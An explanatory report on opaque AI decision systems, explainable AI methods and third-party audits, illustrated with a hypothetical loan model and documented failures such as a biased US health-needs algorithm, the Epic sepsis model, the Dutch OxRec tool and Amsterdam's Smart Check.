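# Opaque AI Systems and Undetected Failures: The Evidence for Explainable AI and Third-Party Audits

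## What it means for an AI system to be opaque, explained or audited

An AI system is opaque when the people who use it, oversee it or are affected by its decisions cannot see how it reaches its outputs. Sometimes its developers cannot see this either. Opacity is common in the software that banks, employers and hospitals use to sort people and cases, and in the large language models behind chatbots. The worry is that an opaque system can go wrong for years without anyone noticing. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed two main remedies, explainable AI and third-party audits. Explainable AI covers methods meant to show people why a model gave an output. A third-party audit is a structured examination of a system, or of the company behind it, by a body that neither built nor uses the system.

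### How a model ends up without a readable rule

Suppose a lender wants software to decide on small loans. It has records of past loans that show the borrower's income, debts, years in the current job and postcode, and whether the borrower repaid. Engineers choose a type of model, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights, and run a training procedure that sets the weights from these records, so nobody at the lender writes down a lending rule. For each past loan, the procedure compares the model's prediction with what the borrower did and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of these steps, the predictions fit the records well and the engineers stop the training.

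Suppose that a factory in one postcode closed during the years the records cover, and many of its workers defaulted. The postcode then predicts default in the records, and training makes the model rely heavily on it because the procedure does not distinguish causes from coincidences. Some years later the workers have moved away or found other jobs, but the model still marks down a nurse on a steady salary who rents a flat there. The postcode is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Engineers usually hold back some of the old records to test a model, but that test will not catch the problem, because the held-back records also include the factory's defaults and the postcode helps the model predict them.

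Could someone just read the weights? With the simplest models, yes. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, multiplies each input by one weight, adds up the results into a score *s*, and turns the score into a probability:

*s* = *b* + *w*₁ · income + *w*₂ · debt + *w*₃ · years in job + *w*₄ · postcode

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Here *b* is a constant, and "postcode" is 1 for the factory's district and 0 for anywhere else. If *w*₄ is 1.1, living in the district multiplies the odds of default by e^1.1, or about three, whatever the applicant earns. Anyone who knows the formula can see this effect and ask why it is there.

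Now suppose the model is a small neural network with 100 inputs and two layers of 200 units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of everything in the layer before, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The network has 60,601 adjustable numbers. The postcode feeds into all 200 units in the first layer, where it is combined with income and every other input, and the second layer combines those results again, so no single number is the weight on the postcode. Its influence depends on the rest of the application, so it might decide the outcome for young renters and hardly count for homeowners. The engineers can print all 60,601 numbers and still not know how the postcode affects decisions. Deleting the postcode column may not help much, because another column, such as the branch where the customer applied, can carry nearly the same information.

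### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity that people tend to confuse. The first is deliberate secrecy. A lender, for example, may keep its model private to protect it from competitors or to stop applicants from gaming it. The second is lack of technical training, since most applicants could not follow the code even if the lender shared it. The third is the complexity of learned models, which even experts with full access cannot follow.

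The distinction matters because removing one source of opacity can leave the others in place. A court order to publish the model would end the secrecy, but the nurse would still lack the training to interpret a file of 60,601 numbers. Hiring an expert would make up for the lack of training, but the expert would still have to deal with the model's complexity.

A fourth, more practical source of opacity, which is not on Burrell's list, is that often nobody records whether the outputs proved right. This hides the quality of the decisions rather than the way the system reached them, but it leaves an overseer just as uninformed. The problem is inherent in lending, because the nurse whom the lender refuses never gets the chance to repay a loan. Statisticians call it the selective labels problem when outcomes exist only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. *Characterizing Fairness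 Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this problem in criminal justice as well as credit.

Repayment data can be missing for most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) draws on public files from the US online lender LendingClub, which include the first three digits of each applicant's ZIP code. For 2012, the files yield 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejected applications, so 86 per cent of applicants have no repayment record. Lenders commonly train their models on accepted applicants alone, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes, or fill the gap with "reject inference", which assigns guessed outcomes to the people they turned away. If the lender has recently accepted hardly anyone from the factory's district, it has the least evidence for those guesses in the district where the model is wrong.

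In other fields the outcome exists, but it comes late or nobody records it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, lists correct answers that are delayed, costly or missing among the obstacles to monitoring AI systems in use. It also lists logs scattered across separate infrastructure. A readable scoring table can fail unnoticed for the same reasons, and explaining its outputs would not supply the missing records.

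### Disclosure, explanation and audit

"Transparency" is often used to mean three different things. One is disclosure, in which a company publishes information such as what data it used or how its model did in tests. Readers see only what the company chose or was legally required to publish, and they have to trust that it is accurate. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "transparency" only for this kind of public disclosure. They treat it as a baseline that auditors can add to by checking whether the published material is accurate and by examining material too sensitive to publish.

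NIST also distinguishes disclosure from explanation, more strictly than everyday usage does. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. An earlier NIST draft (2021) tied transparency to whether people have enough information to judge compliance, and explainability to whether they can easily understand how the model operates.

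An explanation answers a question about why the model gave an output. The most direct way to get one is to use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough that people can read its rule, such as a scoring table with a dozen lines. For a model that nobody can read, developers add a post-hoc explanation, which a program or a person produces afterwards. A common type is feature attribution, which assigns each part of the input a share of the responsibility for the output. A crude version for the nurse would swap her postcode for a typical one, run the model again and note how far the predicted risk falls, then do the same with her income and her debts. Two reasonable choices of "typical" value can produce different shares.

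The text that a language model produces on the way to its answer, called its chain of thought, looks like an explanation of that answer. Whether it explains anything depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. How plausible an explanation sounds does not show whether it is faithful. For example, a letter that gives the nurse "short employment history" as the reason may describe her file correctly and sound sensible, even though her postcode made the difference.

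An audit covers more than a single output, and it ends in a judgement. Brundage and colleagues describe a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can rely on the result. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the auditor measures the system against criteria fixed beforehand. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also calls for a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, because a report without one is hard to act on. Auditors may well use explanations in their work.

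Within an audit, Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. Suppose the lender states that its loan model predicted 94 per cent of outcomes correctly on 10,000 held-back loans. An auditor reruns the test, gets 94 per cent and verifies the claim. But the test loans date from the years of the factory closure, so the test does not detect the nurse's problem. Only an evaluation of how the model treats present-day applicants could find it. Companies can make claims too trivial to be worth verifying, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also apply outside standards.

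### Who audits, and what they may see

Auditors are usually classified by their relation to the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a first-party audit as a company's examination of its own products. A second-party audit comes from a contractual counterparty or someone it hires, such as a public agency that checks software for bias before buying it. A third-party audit comes from an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. For the loan model, these auditors might be the lender's own risk team, a smaller bank that wants to license the model, and an outside testing firm.

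Sources disagree about whether an auditor paid by the audited company is a third party. If the lender hires and pays the testing firm, Cen and Alur call the firm an "external" auditor and reserve "third-party" for people the audited company did not hire, such as journalists and regulators. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would call the same firm's work a second-party audit. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) accepts an independent outsider as a third party and uses "second-party" for a customer or another team within the same organisation. Sources also disagree about whether journalists and academics who test a system from outside are auditing it. *Outsider Oversight* credits them with exposing important weaknesses but says this work is not conventionally considered an audit. If "third-party" means only that the auditor neither built nor uses the system, all of these outsiders qualify when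 their examination is structured. Payment is then a separate question, but an important one, because a firm that qualifies may still want the lender to hire it again.

Audits differ in how much the auditor can see, whoever the auditor is. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. The auditor can still submit the nurse's application twice, changing only the postcode. If the lender's software refuses one copy and approves the other, the auditor has shown that the postcode matters for this applicant, without seeing the model's weights. However, this test depends on the auditor thinking to vary the postcode.

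Partial, or grey-box, access also shows a tester some of what lies behind the answer, such as the raw scores, samples of internal logs or a language model's written reasoning. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 10 per cent, and the postcode raises an applicant's risk from 3 to 9 per cent. Two copies of the application that differ only in postcode are both approved, so a black-box tester sees no difference, but a tester with the scores can see the effect. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's internal values and weights and, in Brundage and colleagues' definition, the training data. The auditor can then trace how the postcode affects the calculation, look for unsuspected dependences and perhaps find the cluster of factory defaults in the old records.

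Access to documents and staff can give an auditor information that the model itself cannot. Brundage and colleagues list board minutes, decision logs, incident reports, interviews and casual conversations with employees. An analyst at the lender, for example, may have emailed about the odd refusal rate in one district and been told that the model was performing well. An auditor could not find that email by examining the model's weights. Cen and Alur similarly argue that black-box tests cannot establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. An advantage of such tests is that their results clearly come from the system itself. How much access an auditor needs is in dispute.

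The more independent auditors are of an AI company, the less access they tend to have to its systems. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) matches types of auditor with the access they typically have: white-box for a company's internal teams, grey-box for trusted third-party auditors, and black-box for outside researchers and ordinary users.

### Trust and trustworthiness

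Supporters of audits often say that audits will build trust. In discussing relations between people, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. Either can exist without the other. The entry also distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is trust in someone who is trustworthy. A customer who reads a clean report from a respected auditor may be justified in trusting the lender, but that trust may not be well grounded if the auditor never tested the lender's use of postcodes.

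The entry reports the philosopher Annette Baier's view that people can rely on an alarm clock, and feel disappointed when it breaks, but the clock cannot betray them. So "trust in AI" is perhaps best read as reliance on a system together with trust in the people who build and check it. The entry adds that, past some point, monitoring people more closely means trusting them less. An audit may therefore shift part of the public's trust from the lender to the auditor, who then has to deserve it, more than it increases trust in the lender.

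In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that more trust is a poor aim in itself, since the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. She wants people to place and refuse trust intelligently. According to the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, audit can contribute to this indirectly by supporting trustworthiness, which helps people judge where to place their trust. By that standard, an audit succeeds when it lowers confidence in a bad system.

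### The argument for explanations and audits

The case for both remedies comes down to four premises:

1. Failures of AI systems often leave no trace in ordinary use.
2. The people who could find these failures lack the access or the incentive to do so.
3. Explanations or audits would reveal the failures.
4. Once someone discovers a failure, correction follows, and so does trust that the system or company deserves.

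The premises form a chain, so the argument can be weak even if each premise is likely. If each of the four premises held in 80 per cent of the cases where the earlier ones held, the whole argument would hold in about 41 per cent of cases.

The loan model fits the claim about missing traces unusually well. The nurse sees one refusal and has nothing to compare it with, while the lender sees few defaults among the people it accepted and concludes that the model works. Testing before release is not enough because, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out, data and users change afterwards. Many other failures are easy to notice, such as a chatbot insulting customers. Nobody can simply count both kinds and compare them, because the count would miss the unnoticed failures.

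The lender's staff can examine the system but have little incentive to, while the applicants, who do have a reason to examine it, lack access. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that incentives to report incidents were lacking, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. A lender rarely has no incentive at all, though, because it loses interest payments when it turns away good customers and may face a lawsuit.

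Most of the technical difficulty lies in the claim that explanations or audits would reveal failures. Either the explanation must be faithful and someone must read it and notice the problem, or an auditor must run the right test and have enough access to do so. A complaints line, a leak from an employee, or a few loans granted to applicants the model would refuse could also expose the postcode problem, possibly for less money.

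After the problem is discovered, the lender might fix the model, dispute the finding, keep it quiet, or delete the postcode column but keep the branch column, which has the same effect. The lender may repair the model without gaining trust, or it may gain unearned trust by commissioning a weak audit, a practice critics call audit washing.

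## How failures in deployed systems went unnoticed, and who found them

The nurse and her lender are invented, but researchers, inspectors and journalists have documented real systems that went wrong, some for years. Their reports are most relevant to the first two claims in the argument for explanations and audits, which are that failures are often invisible in ordinary use and that the people who could find them lack the access or the incentive.

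### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

Large US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

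The hospital wanted to identify the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Cost looks like a sensible substitute because sick people cost more to treat and insurers already record what is spent.

Using cost as a proxy for health need can hide a bias, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients but only $1,600 on Black patients, who get less care for the same illnesses. A White patient with four conditions costs $8,000, and so does a Black patient with five. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives both patients the same score. Comparing the predictions with the year's bills would reveal no error, even if the developer checked each race separately. But if the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of $8,000 or more,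 it takes the White patient with four conditions and turns away a Black patient with four, who costs $6,400.

In symbols, let *R* be the score, *C* the cost and *H* the number of illnesses. The developer's check by race asks whether average cost is the same for both groups at a given score:

E[*C* | *R*, Black] = E[*C* | *R*, White]

In the example this holds exactly. The check that matters to patients puts illness in place of cost:

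E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White]

This fails whenever one group receives less spending for the same illness, however accurate the model is about cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' risk scores with how ill they were, using diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the costs of these sicker Black patients were about the same as those of healthier White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

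Simpler fairness checks would also have missed the problem. Black patients had a slightly higher average score than White patients, and they filled 18.2 per cent of the programme's places while making up about 12 per cent of the sample. Those figures alone might have suggested that the software favoured them. But Black patients also had an average of 1.90 active illnesses, against 1.20 for White patients, so their scores and share of places should have been much higher. They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits, which is consistent with getting less routine care.

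Explanations of individual scores would probably not have helped. Feature attribution might have shown that past claims and diagnoses raised a patient's predicted cost, as they should in a cost model. The researchers needed to know what the model predicted, which could have been documented in one sentence, and they needed health records to see that the choice of what to predict mattered.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. According to Becker's Hospital Review, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients. HealthExec reported that retraining the model on health and cost together reduced the bias by 84 per cent, and that the researchers were still working with the company unpaid. The study did not name the product, but the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue whose reports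 on the case include Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), lists it under the company Optum. It is less clear what the software's users did next. Eight large health insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment to Scientific American.

A poor choice of target also made a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early, look more accurate than it was. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*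 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

Most of the gap comes from how each side defined success. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, because an alert at that point is no use as a warning. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients. Jercich's *Research suggests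 Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study.

About 70 of every 1,000 hospitalisations at Michigan involved sepsis. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and 12 per cent of those alerts were correct, so it caught roughly 22 cases and missed the other 48. Doctors and nurses almost certainly noticed so many false alarms, but from the ward they could not easily see how many cases the model missed, or whether its alerts added anything to what they already suspected.

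Epic's model was a regression with fixed weights, which an expert can read, but it was opaque because Epic kept it proprietary. An explanation might have helped here, because a doctor who saw antibiotics listed among the inputs could have guessed that the model was partly following decisions colleagues had already made.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees. It is harder to interpret than the original but performs better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version, which each health system had first tuned to its own patients, had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis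 that begins within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

Michigan's figure may not apply to every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital has to test the model on its own patients to know how well it works for them.

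### Readable models that still failed

The Dutch probation service's use of OxRec suggests that opacity may not be the main reason failures go unnoticed, because the tool's formula and weights are public. Probation officers advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders, and in 2018 they began using OxRec to calculate a person's probability of reoffending within two years from thirteen facts, such as age, sex and substance abuse. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports that the tool is used about 44,000 times a year.

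In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) compared the formula with the software the service was running. Its report *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* describes three programming faults. The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who were not in prison. It counted prisoners held for less than six months as not in prison. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. The inspectors established from the code, its version history and the design documents that all three faults dated from the tool's introduction, which means that every probability OxRec had produced for about seven years was wrong.

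Most of the errors were modest. For general reoffending, the tool's underestimates averaged 4.9 percentage points and its overestimates 6.2. The inspectors ran every possible combination of answers through both the tool as used and the version its developer intended. The risk category for general reoffending differed in about 21 per cent of combinations, and in two-thirds of those the tool as used had set it too low. The programming faults alone do not explain the 21 per cent, because the intended version also corrected some problems of method, such as treating everyone as free of severe mental illness. The figure also does not represent a share of real people, because some combinations may hardly ever occur. In its press release, the inspectorate nevertheless referred to approximately a quarter of the recommendations (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026).

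The swap went unnoticed for so long because the output always looked plausible, probation officers could not see the weights on their screens, and the service had no clear policy for checking the tool periodically. The law professor Gijs van Dijck examined OxRec and warned in 2020 that its neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity, but nobody could have found the swap by studying the published formula, because that formula was correct. A defence lawyer could in principle have found it by applying the formula to the client's thirteen answers and comparing the result with the probability stated in the advice to the court.

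The service corrected the swapped formulas in the autumn of 2025 and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. That day, the state secretary for justice told parliament that nobody can now establish whether the errors changed officers' advice, let alone court decisions (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). The service plans to bring the tool back after repairs. An investigation into whether its neighbourhood and income variables discriminate was still under way when the government answered written questions from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house.

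Amsterdam's welfare department also had a readable model, and it tested the model far more carefully. Smart Check flagged welfare applications for investigation. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed to show how each input changes the score. It had 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality and age. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes how the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and then tried it on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants.

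The model turned out to be biased against people without Dutch nationality. Based on the figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, it flagged roughly 53 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, 18 of them wrongly, and 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, 14 of them wrongly. The city measured bias by comparing 18 with 14 because it cared about the burden of needless investigations. Looking only at the people flagged gives the opposite result, because the model was wrong about 40 per cent of the flagged Dutch applicants and 33 per cent of the flagged non-Dutch ones. Inspecting the model would not have settled which comparison to use.

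Amsterdam then changed how much weight each past case carried in training, and the gap it cared about nearly disappeared. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but a council of benefit recipients and advocates wanted it stopped.

In the summer of 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, was barely better at finding problem applications, and its bias had reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women 22 per cent more likely than men. Lighthouse Reports could explain the extra flags, because problem cases were far more common in the training data than among real applicants, but it had no clear explanation for the reversed bias. The journalists also found that the model wrongly flagged parents more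 often, a comparison the city had not made.

Amsterdam announced in November 2023 that it was dropping Smart Check, and the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the model as out of use. The decisions went back to caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their bias.

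### Faults that outsiders could find

Outsiders can find some faults without a company's internal data. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They collected 1,270 pictures of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries, classified them by skin type, and ran them through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. A company that tested its software mainly on photographs of lighter-skinned men would see high overall accuracy and miss the problem. The companies could have assembled a more varied set of photographs themselves.

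In a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products and added one each from Amazon and Kairos. The three original companies had all released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for the same group was 31.4 per cent and Kairos's was 22.5 per cent. Publicity seems to have made the named companies act. But the first study had not measured Amazon and Kairos, so they may also have been improving, from a worse starting point.

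In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the victims knew immediately that something was wrong. The national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who might be defrauding the benefits system. According to the Pulitzer Center, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt. Parents and their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal. The algorithm's role became public in 2019, and the government resigned in 2021.

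Each accused parent could see an error in her own case, but not whom else the system had selected or that so many of them had a migration background. The number of victims is also a poor measure of the algorithm's error rate, because a risk profile only singles people out. Officials then treated the people it selected as fraudsters and kept doing so when they protested, which a perfectly transparent risk profile would not have prevented. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* nonetheless gives the algorithm a leading role in the scandal.

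### Who could have looked earlier

| System | Time in use | Who found the fault | What they had | Main finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health-needs software | Scores from 2013; findings published in 2019 | University and hospital researchers | Scores, health records, claims, knowledge of the target | 4.8 chronic conditions for Black patients and 3.8 for White patients at the same score | The maker confirmed the bias; retraining cut it by 84% |
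| Epic sepsis model | Released in 2018; findings published in 2021 | Researchers at a hospital that used it | Scores and patient records | AUC of 0.63, against 0.76 to 0.83 reported by Epic | New version in 2022; over 100 organisations still on the old one in August 2025 |
| Commercial face analysis | On sale when tested; findings published in 2018 | Outside academics | Black-box access and their own photographs | Errors up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men | The three named companies improved their products |
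| Dutch childcare benefits | Wrongful accusations over six years | Parents, lawyers, journalists, members of parliament | Individual cases, then official records | Nearly 35,000 parents wrongly accused | The government resigned in 2021 |
| OxRec | 2018 to February 2026 | State inspectorate | Code, version history, design documents | Swapped formulas; no correct probability since introduction | Repair in 2025, pause in February 2026 |
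| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Pilot in summer 2023 | The city itself, then journalists | Results of investigations, by group | Bias reversed after the city's correction | The city dropped it in November 2023 |

For most entries in the table, a pattern of errors showed up only when someone collected many cases and compared them with the right answers, whether or not individual errors were visible. The stronger claim that failures leave no trace in ordinary use best fits OxRec and the health-needs software, where every individual output looked reasonable and the people affected had nothing to compare it with. It only partly fits the sepsis model, because the false alarms were obvious but the missed cases were not. It does not fit the benefits scandal, in which thousands of people knew they had been wronged.

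The cases suggest that incentives were a bigger problem than access, at least for the organisations that ran the systems. Hospitals had the scores and the patient records, and the probation service had the software and the published formula. None of them needed a new technique to find the fault. Rotterdam suspended its welfare fraud model after a 2023 investigation found bias. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias either. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

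These organisations had some reason to trust their software. A hospital that buys from a large supplier may reasonably assume that the supplier has tested the product, and the probation service chose OxRec partly because scientists had developed it and validated it on Dutch data. But an organisation can often keep using a system without checking it, whereas a check costs money and may reveal a problem that the organisation must then fix. The probation service had five years' warning about possible discrimination, but it judged that there was none and took no steps to measure it.

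The main obstacle for outsiders was getting access. Lighthouse Reports had spent more than a year fighting for material in other investigations, so it was surprised when Amsterdam agreed to its request at once. Privacy law still prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

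Outcome data exposed the faults in the health-needs software, the sepsis model and Smart Check, and *Gender Shades* used the closest equivalent, photographs with known answers. The OxRec inspectors looked inside the system, but they did so to compare its code with a specification, which is ordinary software checking. Nobody found any of these faults through an explanation of a model's output. This suggests that explanations are not necessary for finding failures. It is weaker evidence about whether they would be useful, because hardly anyone tried them.

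### The failures missing from the record

These published cases are a biased sample because they include only failures that somebody found. Suppose 100 systems have faults that users notice and another 100 have faults that nobody can see from the outside. If investigators find 90 of the first kind and 10 of the second, nine in ten published cases will involve visible faults, even though the two kinds are equally common. Case reports therefore probably understate how often failures are hidden from the outside, and by an unknown amount.

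The same bias affects how long failures seem to last. OxRec's faults lasted about seven years, but a fault that began in the same month and is still undetected has lasted longer and does not appear in any table. The bias also affects which detection methods seem to work, because researchers with outcome data find the faults that such data can reveal. If a model relies on a spurious signal that currently works well, its outcomes may look fine, and only an examination of the model would expose the problem. Outcome data also reveal little when an organisation never learns the right answer, such as whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it.

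Of these discoveries, the OxRec error is perhaps the least affected by selection bias. The inspectorate found the swapped formulas in its first investigation of algorithms. The earlier warning about discrimination had helped draw its attention to the tool, but nobody had suspected this error. Although this is a single case, finding such a basic error on the first attempt suggests that similar errors may be fairly common in government software. Testing randomly chosen deployed systems would give a better estimate of how common they are.

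Case reports also lack a comparison group. To say that opacity lets failures go unnoticed, one would want to know how often they go unnoticed in similar transparent systems, and nobody has counted. The Dutch inspection offers a very small comparison. The probation service also uses three scoring tools for sex offenders, which show staff how many points each answer adds, and the inspectors found no faults in how the software calculated those scores. Perhaps staff would have noticed a wrong total, or perhaps adding whole numbers is harder to program incorrectly.

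## What explanation methods reveal in deliberately flawed models

Controlled experiments can show whether explanations expose a flaw, which the cases of deployed systems could not. Researchers deliberately train a model with a flaw, usually a reliance on a spurious signal, and then apply an explanation method to it. Because they know what the flaw is, they can tell whether the method exposes it. They can also repeat the test on a sound model to count false alarms.

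### How the main methods work

A common form of feature attribution uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a simplified version of the lender's model predicts the risk of default from income and postcode. One applicant has a low income and lives in the factory's district. A program runs the model four times, replacing any of her details it leaves out with typical values from other applicants. The predicted risk is 0.2 with neither of her own details, 0.5 with only her income, 0.6 with only her postcode and 0.8 with both.

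How much of the rise from 0.2 to 0.8 comes from her income? It adds 0.3 if it goes in first (0.5 − 0.2), but only 0.2 if her postcode is already there (0.8 − 0.6). The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

income = ½ × (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.25

postcode = ½ × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.35

The shares add up to 0.6, which is the whole rise. With *n* inputs, the same averaging gives input *i* the share

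φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in the set *S* have the applicant's own values and the rest have typical values. The sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. A model with 100 inputs has 2⁹⁹ such sets for each input (about 6 × 10²⁹), so programs estimate the shares from a sample.

A share of 0.35 would alert anyone who already thinks a postcode is a bad reason to refuse a loan. It does not show that the reason is bad, because a genuine cause of default would get its share in the same way. Shapley values can also hide a signal that enters through two columns. Suppose the lender adds the branch where the customer applied, and the model responds identically whether it gets the district from the postcode, the branch or both. Income then has the largest share, at 0.23, and postcode and branch have 0.18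 each, although the model relies on the district as much as before.

For images, many attribution methods use gradients. They calculate how much the score for a class, such as "arthritis", would change if each pixel changed slightly, and display the result as a heatmap. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of many slightly noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backprop keeps only positive contributions as it works backwards through the network.

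A concept test measures a model's response to something people have a name for, such as a hospital tag. The user collects images with and without the tag, records the values that each produces inside one layer of the network, and fits a simple linear classifier that separates the two groups. The classifier's weights give a direction **v**, which points from "no tag" towards "tag". The sensitivity of class *k* to the concept is then

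*S* = ∇*f*ₖ(**h**) · **v**

where **h** stands for the layer's values and *f*ₖ for the score of class *k*. A positive number means that a push towards "tag" raises the score. The best-known version is called TCAV.

Ranking of training examples traces a decision back to past cases. For the nurse's refusal, it might list old loans to factory workers who defaulted. The direct way to do this would be to delete one old loan, retrain the model, measure how its error on the nurse's case changes, and repeat this for every loan. Influence functions approximate the answer without retraining:

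*I*(*x*ₜ, *x*ᵢ) = −∇ℓ(*x*ₜ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*x*ᵢ)

Here ℓ is the model's error on a single case, the gradients measure how that error changes with each weight, and the matrix *H* describes the curvature of the training error as the weights change. The further the result is from zero, the more the old case *x*ᵢ mattered to the new case *x*ₜ.

### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether attribution, concept tests and training-example ranking would reveal deliberately planted flaws to someone unaware of them. For example, an engineer might receive a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays without knowing that it relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its images.

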